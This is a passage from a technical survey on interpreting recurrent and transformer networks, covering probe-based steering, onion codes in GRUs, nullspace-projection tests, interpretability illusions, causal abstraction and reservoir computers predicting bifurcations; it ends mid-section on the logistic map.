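Suppose the target has variance 1. A high-variance direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and a low-variance direction has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. The low-variance direction explains only 1% of the target's variance but has 99.8% of the squared weight. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, and the share of variance that the probe explains falls only from 26% to 24.8%.

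This matters for steering because Emneby and colleagues make the smallest edit that changes the probe's output by the desired amount. For a weight vector **w** and a change of 1, that edit is **w**/|**w**|². With the least-squares probe, the edit moves the activation by 0.1 along the quiet direction and 0.005 along the loud one, so it has almost no effect if the network uses only the loud direction. With the ridge probe, the edit moves the activation by 2.2 along the loud direction.

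Even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it in a finite sample. The typical size of that covariance is σ_v σ_f/√n, where n is the number of samples, σ_v is the standard deviation of the hidden state along the direction, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a least-squares weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

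Emneby and colleagues tested this on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3, the process with three hidden causes. They fitted probes for the belief state on every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by probability. They then steered the network towards 496 target beliefs and compared its next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones for each target. Their reference method was Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds directions by optimising the results of interventions.

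| Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Angle to the DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 28.9° |
| DAS | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.88 × 10⁻³ | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its steering error was about 110 times larger. On held-out sequences, it still decoded about ten times more accurately and steering with it still had almost no effect, so measuring held-out decoding accuracy did not reveal the problem.

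In the least-squares probe, 91.5% of the squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The standard deviation along that direction is about a billionth. Differences that small are lost in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on numbers near 1, so the direction may be little more than rounding error. Refitting the least-squares probe without such directions would show how much of the failure depends on them.

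The same pattern appeared in the language model Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth. Edits based on the least-squares probe did no better than leaving the model unedited, with an error of 13.7 in both cases. The ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1 and DAS to 6.4. This time the problem was visible on held-out data, where the least-squares probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

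But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one that steered best. Choosing it by decoding accuracy on Mess3 would have favored the least-squares probe. They also prove only that least squares is prone to this failure, not that ridge regression finds what the network uses. Their proof covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes in practice sort states into categories.

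The Mess3 result is also better evidence about probes than about how the transformer computes. The edits were at the final normalisation, just before the output layer. In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so any directions at that point that fully control the output also control the belief it implies. Successful steering there doesn't show that earlier layers compute with beliefs.

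### What carries over to recurrent states

Both of these networks are transformers, so the finding that their high-variance directions were the useful ones may not hold for an LSTM or Mamba. The formula for the probe's weights still applies to the states of those models, because it describes a fit to any set of vectors.

In a state-space model, the variance along a direction depends partly on the choice of coordinates, which has no effect on the outputs. If someone rescaled the low-variance component in the example to be 100 times larger, it would have variance 1 and covariance 0.1. Least squares would make the same predictions, but with a weight of 0.1 on this component, and the smallest edit would move the state by 1.9 along the other component. Steering would now work, although neither the model's behaviour nor the fitting method had changed. Ridge regression also depends on the coordinates,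 because it penalises the weights.

Some recurrent networks produce their output from directions along which the hidden state varies little. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNNs to trace a circle clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. In a network that started with small output weights, the two directions with the most variance were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In a network that started with large output weights, the top two directions captured almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction required eight. The highest-variance activity in that second network rotated the same way for both cues.

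In their explanation, the output is the product of the size of the output weights, the size of the activity, and the correlation between the two. The activity can't become very small without making the network unstable, so if the output weights are large, the correlation has to be small to keep the output at the right size. Initial output weights had the same effect across five tasks. In a network with large output weights, a strong ridge penalty could suppress the directions that produce the output, so the penalty needs to be chosen by intervention there too.

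The choice may matter for Mamba, since Wagh and Singh describe the token outputs of their small pretrained model as severely anisotropic, meaning they spread very unevenly across directions.

Emneby and colleagues measured the effect of steering on the next symbol. In a recurrent network, a steering test also has to track later outputs, because a direction that seems to have no effect at first can change them, as the silent partner did in the two-memory example.

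### Tokens stored by size

A linear probe can also miss a quantity that the network uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at its own scale rather than in its own direction.

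A one-number version shows how such a code works. Let the token X be +1 and Y be −1, and let each token enter the state at 0.4 times the size of the one before it. The sequence XYY gives

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The result is positive, so the first token is X. Subtracting its contribution leaves −0.56, so the second token is Y. Subtracting that token's contribution of −0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also Y. This works because each token's contribution is larger in magnitude than those of all later tokens combined.

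When the eight possible three-token sequences are ordered from highest state to lowest, the third token alternates between X and Y. The best threshold on the state therefore classifies the third token correctly in only five of the eight cases. Someone who knows the code can still edit the state easily. Adding 0.8 to 0.44, the state for XYY, gives 1.24, the state for XXY, while adding 0.32 gives 0.76, the state for XYX. Both edits increase the state, and their size determines which token changes.

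The trained GRUs have more dimensions, but the principle is the same. During the repeat phase, the network outputs the token with the largest scale and receives it back as its next input. It can then remove that token from the state, so that the next token has the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

In GRUs with 64 units, a linear probe had an accuracy of 1% and an ordinary nonlinear probe 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time reached 97%. The researchers then replaced single tokens by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position, to the hidden state. The network repeated the edited sequence correctly 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the best edit that assumed linear subspaces. When the researchers fixed two of the scaling parameters instead of learning them, the success rate fell to 21%. The network therefore used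 information that the linear probe failed to recover.

Giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take about 300 directions, but a 64-unit state can hold only 64 perpendicular ones. Networks with 512 or more units used separate linear subspaces for the positions, and a linear probe read their states with at least 97% accuracy. The feedback during repetition also affected the linear probe's accuracy, which reached 89% when Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs.

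The onion edits also worked on the large networks, with 95% accuracy at 512 units. The researchers think the edits could imitate the large networks' gates, which close one after another as the sequence goes on. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the code that inspired it.

Onion codes suit tasks that read a memory in a fixed order, but would make it awkward to look up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes also occur in LSTMs, state-space models and transformers, but did not test this.

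### Does the architecture favour linear codes?

Linear probes often work. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear encodings of sentiment, of the latitude and longitude of places, and of the link between countries and capitals. It also lists exceptions, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The control tasks showed that a linear probe is less able than a nonlinear one to compute the answer itself. A linear direction is also simple to edit.

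Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture requires linear codes. Layers add their results to the residual stream. Attention heads apply linear maps to the content they copy from it, and the output layer is also linear. If one of these maps reads a feature as **w**·h, all contexts with the same value of the feature must give the same **w**·h. Their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to **w**, so the information this map reads always lies in the same subspace.

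The argument is valid but proves less than its conclusion suggests. Saurez and colleagues apply it to "communicable" features, and their definition already requires that a linear map can recover the feature. The theorem doesn't show that everything a network uses is communicable, and they acknowledge that features acting through nonlinear gating may be exceptions.

Their experiment supports the more modest claim that a network with a nonlinear readout can learn a linear code but need not. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output network in place of the usual linear layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded.

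The assumptions hold only in part for a recurrent state. The GRUs that learned onion codes had a linear output layer, so a linear map had to be able to read the token due for output at each step, but not the tokens still waiting, because the network had further steps to unpack them. A hidden state is mostly information kept for later, and the architectural argument doesn't cover information that no linear map has yet read. GRUs and LSTMs also pass their states through nonlinear gates at every step.

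State-space models come closer to meeting the assumptions, because both the update and the readout y_t = C_t h_t are linear once the coefficients are known. But in Mamba, C_t depends on the current token, so the direction the layer reads from its state keeps changing. Older contributions also shrink, so a single memory that halves at every step stores its inputs at different magnitudes, as the one-number model does.

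When memories decay at different rates, inputs of different ages can lie along different directions in the hidden state. With decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5, two memories that receive x₁ and then x₂ hold 0.9x₁ + x₂ and 0.5x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4x₁, so a linear probe can recover both inputs exactly. Two numbers are not enough to separate three arbitrary inputs this way, and a long text has far more inputs than a layer has decay rates.

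Another difficulty is that the linear recurrence described earlier carries a belief state only up to a scale factor, because it can't divide by the total. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in programs where a variable may change at random and a later print statement rules out some possibilities. Each such observation can shrink the unnormalised belief, and the paper gives sequences on which its size falls exponentially.

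Suppose one history leaves the state at (0.2, 0.1) and another leaves it at (0.02, 0.01). Both states represent a two-thirds probability of the first possibility, because the first number is two-thirds of the sum. A later nonlinear layer can do this division, but a linear probe can't. If the probe is accurate when the numbers are large, its output will change as they shrink, even though the probability they represent stays the same.

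## Testing whether a network uses what a probe finds

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe finds by editing the hidden state h along the probe's direction. If w is the unit vector in that direction, the state's coordinate along it is w·h, which researchers commonly change in one of several ways.

| Edit | New state | What a change in the output could show |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | h − (w·h)w | The network needs this direction |
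| Swapping in the coordinate of a state h′ from another input | h + (w·h′ − w·h)w | The coordinate carries a value that the network uses |
| Steering by a chosen amount c | h + cw | Pushing along this direction can move the output |

Deletion sets the coordinate to zero, a value it may never take in normal use. The tanh parity network described earlier keeps its state near 0.995 or −0.995. Once set to zero, the state stays there, because tanh(0) = 0, and the network can no longer compute the parity. Swapping uses a value from a real run, but that value may never have occurred together with the rest of the state. Steering is the least specific, because a large enough push along almost any direction that affects the output will change it.

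### Deletion and the refitted probe

Deleting the direction a probe reads may not show whether the network needs the quantity, because the state can store that quantity in more than one place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang gives the example of a state h = (y, y), which stores the same binary quantity twice. If the probe reads the first number, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The probe then fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number. If the later layers use only the second number, the output stays the same even though the network depends on y. If they use only the first, the output collapses even though y is still in the state.

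The problem is that a new probe fitted after the deletion can be about as accurate as the original. Jiang tested this in four-layer transformers, Mambas, Mamba-2s, LSTMs and GRUs on three tasks: parity, rearranging three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. For Mamba on parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting. Across all tasks and architectures, with four random seeds each, 58 of the 60 refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

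Iterative nullspace projection fits a probe, deletes the direction it reads, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance or a limit is reached. Researchers then delete all of these directions from the hidden states as the network runs, to test whether it can work without the information linear probes can read. Deleting dozens of directions can damage the network whatever they encode, so Jiang compared the result with that of deleting random subspaces of the same size.

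The measure was relative accuracy loss, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the network does no better than guessing. On parity and rearranging objects, the small networks had lost at most 0.049 when one direction was deleted. Deleting the full set produced losses between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces produced losses of at most 0.039. Two pretrained models were also fine-tuned on parity. The transformer Pythia-160M lost 0.71 and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, but both lost less than 0.03 when random subspaces of equal size were deleted. Deletion in the pretrained models was often incomplete, with probe accuracy falling to chance before the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs.

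Some of the drops in the small networks' performance were almost inevitable. On parity and rearranging objects, most of the edits came after the last layer, where only normalisation and the output layer remain. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, it can hardly use information that no linear probe can detect. The bracket task is a better test because the edits came at earlier layers. On that task, deleting 32 of 128 directions lowered performance by 0.83 in the transformer and by 0.56 and 0.67 in the two kinds of Mamba, while random deletions lowered it by less than 0.04.

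One Mamba on parity was an exception: after 23 deletions, a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. The output layer may have read parity in a form the probe missed, since normalisation is not linear, or the remaining signal may have been too weak for the probe's fitting procedure to pick up. Nullspace projection removes only what linear probes can find, so in a small GRU with an onion code it would remove little of the stored sequence.

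The edits also do not show how Mamba remembers parity. Jiang edited the residual stream after a layer, not the recurrent state inside it. An edit after the last layer changes the answer for the current token but not what the network carries to the next one.

Researchers need to choose the layer carefully, because deleting a probe's direction can have little effect where the probe is most accurate. On the bracket task, the probe for pretrained Mamba reached its highest accuracy, 99.0%, at the last of 24 layers, but deleting its direction there lowered task accuracy by only 0.67 percentage points. The same edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3 points. Researchers also have to edit the same vector they probed. Mamba's code returns a block's output separately from the running residual, so someone who saves only the residual gets the vector from one block too early.

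### Sudoku and maze networks

The refitting objection is relevant to a recent study of Hierarchical Reasoning Models, small recurrent networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states. The fast state changes several times per cycle and the slow state changes once. The network receives the whole puzzle throughout, so each step revises a solution instead of reading a new input.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on the states of 27-million-parameter models for Sudoku and mazes. At the final step, the probes were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell violated a rule, and 92% to 96% accurate at detecting whether a maze path was valid. (The Sudoku figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cells break no rule, because always answering "no violation" might also score well.) But deleting the probes'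 directions had about the same small effect as deleting random ones.

Rodrigues and Kang's result supports the conclusions that the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of these directions and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which edits will matter. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the directions have no causal relevance, because they deleted only single directions from states with 512 dimensions. Such deletions also had almost no effect in Jiang's parity networks, even though the readable directions together accounted for most of the performance on the task. A small effect would be evidence that the network doesn't use information about rule violations only if refitted probes also failed after the deletion.

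Their edits to whole states don't have this problem. Setting the slow state to zero at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. Replacing it with the slow state from another puzzle made the answer fit that puzzle's constraints more closely, and even changed some of the digits given in the original puzzle. This is good evidence that the slow state holds information about a particular solution.

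In mazes, which state mattered more depended on whether the states were deleted or swapped. Setting the slow state to zero throughout cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fast state. But swapping in the fast state from another maze cut it by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the final step. This may be because the network can rebuild a missing path more easily than it can recover from a wrong one. The probes decoded path validity from both states and did not reveal this difference.

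Rodrigues and Kang also looked for important features with sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features reduced performance about as much as removing 50 random ones. In a model trained with gradients through all its recurrent steps, performance on Sudoku fell by 29.64 points and 29.63 points, respectively. They take this as evidence that the computation is spread across the state.

A simpler explanation may be that the autoencoder reconstructs the state poorly. Their edit replaces the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the chosen features, and they compare the result with an unedited run. If the reconstruction is poor, accuracy will fall by about the same amount whichever features they remove. A run with the full reconstruction and no features removed would show how much of the loss comes from reconstruction error.

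### Two sets of heads, one effect

Even when editing one part of a network does great damage, other parts may also be responsible. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied this in Mamba's "state sink", the tendency of its timestep gates to respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. The name comes from the attention sink in transformers, where the first token receives a large share of the attention.

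In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one gate. Jiang and Zhang selected "specialist" heads, whose gates responded strongly to the opening marker but not to line breaks, punctuation or spaces. They also selected the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 high-activation heads were also specialists.

They suppressed the output of each set and measured the increase in loss. The loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Each extra nat of loss divides p by about 2.7. The table shows the extra loss compared with suppressing random sets of the same size, so a negative number means that suppressing the set did less damage than suppressing random ones.

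| Model and predictions | Specialists | High-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation heads without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, just after the opening marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, just after the opening marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

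In the larger model, the two sets had comparable effects, so testing only one could have led someone to mistake it for the whole mechanism. But the few shared heads mattered a lot. In three of the four rows, one of the sets did no more damage than random heads once the shared heads were excluded. The best evidence that the two sets matter separately is line-break prediction in the larger model, where both sets still did more damage than random heads after this exclusion.

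The gate signals used to find the specialist heads were a poor guide to how those heads work. Changing the signals raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 15%. Suppressing the heads' output raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, which divides that probability by about 4.5 to 1,500.

The gates may still matter, because the edits removed the part of the gate signal that depends on the token, or replaced it with its median, but left each gate's learned bias in place. The heads could therefore keep writing to the state at a typical rate. The gate variation that identified the heads hardly matters for these predictions. By contrast, in the phonebook experiments of Yarden and colleagues, changing the gates for ten digits could restore or destroy recall.

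The specialists also mattered for finding a fact planted in a text of 1,024 tokens. Suppressing their output reduced the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2's score from 30 out of 30 to zero, while suppressing an equal number of other heads with strong gate signals left it at 30. In the original Mamba, where Jiang and Zhang edited single channels, suppressing either group reduced the score to zero, so the specialists were not the only channels the model needed. They recommend finding a second set of units with a different kind of probe, then suppressing the units unique to each set.

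### An edit that must launch a future

Researchers can edit a recurrent model's state once, let the model run without further input, and check whether all its later predictions change as intended. This is a stricter test than checking only the next output.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applied this test to a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will develop. The model's state had 192 numbers, and its environment was a simulation of two round objects moving and colliding in a flat arena. In some of the training data, one object's velocity changed suddenly.

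They first ran the model on pairs of sequences that were identical until one velocity component changed at a chosen step. From the differences between the hidden states in 1,024 pairs, they extracted a few directions that captured most of the change. They then fitted a linear map, plus a constant, to calculate how far to move the state along each direction, given the objects' positions and velocities and the requested change. To test the map, they added the resulting vector to the state once and let the model predict the next 12 steps on its own.

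Four directions were enough to produce the intended trajectories, but one or two were not, and three were not tested. With the procedure fixed, two of three newly trained models passed the same test. The third produced the intended future in 97% of the cases where the objects would have collided without the edit, but in only 71% of the cases where they would not have. Random edits of equal size failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong object or the wrong time didn't produce the intended result either.

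The method also worked for changes it had not been fitted on. When a request changed both velocity components of one object, the edit succeeded in about 90% of cases, even in models trained only on single-component changes.

The intended edit to an object's position passed the basic trajectory test in all three development models, but so did the controls, a random edit and no edit at all. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that the intended edit had worked.

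Controlling a model's later behaviour by editing its state doesn't explain the state. Replacing the whole state would reveal only the model's behaviour, as with extracted programs, and Liu and Chen show that a change along 4 of 192 directions can have much of the same effect. But in a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, less than 3% of the edit's effect stayed within those four directions after one step. The four coordinates therefore don't have their own update rule, which a checkable explanation would need. They are a convenient way to change the state, but the edit's later effects depend mostly on the rest of the network.

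### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Swapping can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses the quantity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in transformers, but the two-memory model from earlier is enough to show it.

Let the input enter only the slow memory and let the output read only the fast one, so that B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The memories never mix, so the output is always zero. After a single input of 1 the state is (1, 0), and after a single input of 0 it is (0, 0). Along w = (1, 1)/√2, the first state has coordinate 1/√2 and the second has coordinate 0. Replacing the second state's coordinate with the first's adds (0.5, 0.5) to the second state and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. This edit makes w appear to carry the input to the output, even though no input affects the output in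 this model.

The direction w combines two unrelated directions. The slow memory changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction disconnected. The fast memory affects the output but never changes, so its direction is dormant. Swapping along w uses the variation in the slow memory to activate the fast memory. Swapping the whole state instead gives (1, 0), and the output correctly stays at zero.

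Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a transformer that had to complete a sentence with the right name. They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the intervention-based reference method in the Mess3 steering tests, and found the direction in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect many more cases, because a transformer's feedforward layers have many internal directions that don't affect the layer's output. The same effect could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

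They don't reject the method altogether. On the same task, DAS also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments on the model's components confirmed. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches.

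The difficulty comes partly from the choice of coordinates. If we describe the two memories by their sum and their difference, the output is half the sum minus half the difference. The sum and the difference both carry the input, and their effects on the output cancel. The swap changes only the sum, so the effects no longer cancel. Neither pathway is dormant in this description. Makelov and colleagues recognise this alternative, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pathways that cancel exactly.

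### When the mapping can fit anything

A single direction is a very simple mapping from states to variables. *Causal abstraction* is a general framework for testing mappings, including complicated ones. An algorithm abstracts a network if there is a mapping under which editing the algorithm's variables and making the corresponding edits to the network give matching results. This condition is too easy to satisfy if any mapping is allowed.

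The one-number model always outputs its latest input. After it reads inputs a and then b, its state is 0.5a + b. A roundabout algorithm for the same task sets a variable V to 1 if a and b differ, and then outputs 1 if V and a differ.

| a | b | State | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The mapping changes V from 1 to 0, while keeping a at 1, by moving the state from 0.5 to 1.5. The output becomes 1, as the roundabout algorithm predicts. Every other edit of this kind also succeeds, even though the network only compares its state with 1. The mapping is a lookup table that identifies the inputs from the state and picks a state that gives the required output.

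Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, under a few conditions. There must be countably many possible inputs, and different inputs must lead to different states in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables.

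They also trained such mappings on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, which was again to complete a sentence with the right name. After a swap, they still gave the answer the algorithm predicted in up to 100% of test cases, so the mapping must have supplied most of the solution. The mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training data.

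Allowing only linear mappings would rule out the roundabout account, since V runs 0, 1, 1, 0 as the state increases and no threshold can separate the 0s from the 1s. In the language model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear mappings also improved roughly in step with the model's learning of the task. But a linear mapping would miss the onion codes that small GRUs have been shown to use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

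Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that it concerns what a network implements, not what explains its behaviour. In their view, even a contrived mapping gives real control over the network, so one can reasonably say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the mapping. They cite evidence that variables located with linear mappings help predict how a model will handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

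The reply gives a reason to prefer some mappings, but not a way to tell in advance which ones will generalise. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under edits doesn't determine which part of the network represents each variable.

In the one-number model, recurrence doesn't help rule out the roundabout algorithm, even though the same mapping has to work at every step. The algorithm has its own update rule, in which the new a is 1 if the old V and a differ, and the new V is 1 if this new a differs from the next input. It agrees with the network on sequences of 0s and 1s of any length.

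Other inputs do distinguish the roundabout account from the account that the model compares a fading total with a threshold. The fading total correctly predicts when repeated inputs of 0.6 will switch the output, but the roundabout algorithm has no value of V for that input.

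## How recurrent models predict transitions absent from their training data

Some trained recurrent networks correctly predict a change that is absent from their training data. Researchers train them only on data from a physical system's normal operation, then give them an operating condition that the data don't cover. Networks tested this way have predicted roughly the conditions at which a simulated ecosystem collapses or simulated oscillators stop. Most of this research uses reservoir computers, in which training changes only the output weights.

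### An extra input for the parameter

An ordinary reservoir learns to continue a time series. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added an input for a control parameter, such as the load on a power grid. The state of such a parameter-aware reservoir follows

h_t = (1 − α) h_{t-1} + α tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + kV(p − p₀))

Here x_t is the observation at step t and p is the parameter. The matrices W and U and the vector V are random and fixed. The leak rate α sets how much of the old state each step replaces, while k and p₀ scale and shift the parameter so that its effect is comparable to that of the other inputs.

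For training, researchers run the reservoir on recordings made at a few values of p, and supply the correct p with each. They collect the states as the columns of a matrix H, and the observations that came next as the columns of Y. Ridge regression then gives the output weights

C = Y Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + βI)⁻¹

where β is the penalty on large weights. The output layer is in effect a linear probe for the next observation, and the same C has to work at every training value of p. (*RC Prediction* (2026), a software package for these models, also squares every other unit before the readout. The fit is still linear in the weights.)

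After training, each prediction becomes the next input. Replacing x_t with C h_{t-1} gives

h_t = (1 − α) h_{t-1} + α tanh((W + UC) h_{t-1} + kV(p − p₀))

The network now runs on its own, in a closed loop, and p only adds a constant to each unit's input. This constant is enough to cause a bifurcation, as a constant input did in the one-number tanh network.

The designer chooses which quantity the parameter p represents and supplies its value, both during and after training. The network therefore doesn't detect that the parameter exists or that it is drifting. It predicts whether the system would collapse at a given value of p. To predict when a real system will collapse, someone also has to forecast p.

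### Instability inferred from stable examples

In *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Modify Chaotic Memories by Example*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave a reservoir a similar control input, c. They trained it on copies of a chaotic trajectory shifted by 0, 1, 2 and 3 units, with c set to the size of the shift. The closed-loop reservoir then shifted its output correctly for values of c from −40 to 40.

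A harder test used the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection. When its parameter ρ is below about 24.7, the system can settle at either of two fixed points. Above that value both are unstable, and the state circles one and then the other in an irregular, butterfly-shaped pattern. Kim and colleagues trained the reservoir on four trajectories that settled at the fixed points, two at ρ = 23 with c = 0 and two at ρ = 24 with c = 1. When they raised c to 5, the output left the fixed point and traced the butterfly pattern, which was absent from the training trajectories.

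The stable examples contain information about when stability will end. Near a fixed point, the Lorenz system spirals inward at a rate set by the real part of a pair of complex eigenvalues. That rate is 0.054 at ρ = 23 and 0.023 at ρ = 24. A straight line through the two values reaches zero at about 24.72, close to the true transition at 24.74.

The reservoir's own eigenvalues followed a similar trend. When Kim and colleagues linearised the closed-loop network around its fixed point and raised c from 0 to 3, the real parts of the two most unstable eigenvalues moved smoothly from negative to positive. Their reservoir runs in continuous time, where a positive real part means instability, so this explains why the fixed point becomes unstable, but not why the network then produces a butterfly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear mechanism for how the connections stabilise the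 chaotic pattern. They also can't guarantee that a given set of examples will be enough, or say how far apart the examples should be.

Two failures on the same system suggest that predicting the onset of instability requires different information from predicting the behaviour after it. In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel and Ott (2022) trained reservoirs on a Lorenz system in which ρ slowly increased. They supplied a signal that rose steadily with time instead of ρ itself. The first case had no noise, so the training data followed the moving fixed point and contained little evidence of how fast disturbances died out. The reservoir kept following the fixed point after that point had become unstable.

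In the second case, noise kept disturbing the system. The reservoir now predicted the loss of stability, but its output went far outside the butterfly. Patel and Ott think the training data covered a region too far from the chaotic motion. When they combined the reservoir with a physical model too inaccurate to be useful alone, the predictions stayed within bounds and resembled the real motion, though the timing of the transition was still off.

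### How oscillations stop in a reservoir

In *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer*, Sisodia and Jalan (2024) tracked all the eigenvalues of a trained reservoir through a transition. They used two Stuart–Landau oscillators, a standard model of a system that settles into a steady cycle. On their own, the oscillators rotate at 2 and 7 radians per unit of time, but a coupling of strength ε pulls each towards the other. This pull brings both to rest when ε is between 1 and about 3.6, and above that range they oscillate together.

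The transition can be calculated exactly. Near the resting state, the eigenvalues of the equations are

1 − ε + 4.5i ± √(ε² − 6.25)

and their complex conjugates. For ε above 2.5 the square root is a real number, and the largest real part is zero when √(ε² − 6.25) = ε − 1. This gives ε = 3.625.

Sisodia and Jalan trained a 300-unit reservoir at ε = 3.65, 3.70 and 3.75, where the system oscillates. Below about 3.62, the reservoir's oscillations died out. The reservoir runs in discrete steps, so its fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. At ε = 3.62, the magnitude of one complex pair crossed 1, while the other 298 eigenvalues stayed below it. This is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation in the original equations.

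Reservoirs with different random weights have different states, but whenever training succeeded, the crossing occurred near the same ε and at the same angle. Near the transition, the state circles the fixed point, turning at each step by the angle of the critical eigenvalues. The output is a linear combination of the units, so it repeats at the same rate. The output weights can change the height and timing of the wave but not its frequency, so the state must circle at the frequency found in the data. In this reservoir, the angle was 0.0358 of a full turn per step, or about 28 steps per cycle. If each step covers 0.05 units of time, this matches the formula's 4.5 radians per unit of time.

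The critical pair of eigenvalues must also have magnitude 1 at the transition. The other eigenvalues can differ between networks as long as they stay inside the unit circle.

With 50 units instead of 300, the reservoir failed to predict the transition, and no eigenvalues crossed the circle. This agrees with the explanation but adds little to it, because a crossing isn't expected in a network whose output never goes from rest to small oscillations. The eigenvalues show how a successful reservoir produces the transition, but not why ridge regression, fitted only to oscillating data, put the crossing in the right place. One clue is that the oscillations in the data shrink towards zero as ε falls towards 3.625.

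At a second transition, the reservoir differs slightly from the original system. Below ε = 1, the oscillators move at two frequencies at once. In the original equations, two pairs of eigenvalues have real part 1 − ε, so both become unstable at ε = 1. Sisodia and Jalan trained a reservoir at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and two pairs of its eigenvalues crossed the unit circle at angles that matched the two frequencies. But one pair crossed slightly before the other, so the reservoir has a narrow range of ε with only one frequency, which the original system lacks.

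### The end of chaos in the logistic map

The logistic map is a one-line rule that can produce chaos:

x_{t+1} = μ x_t (1 − x_t)

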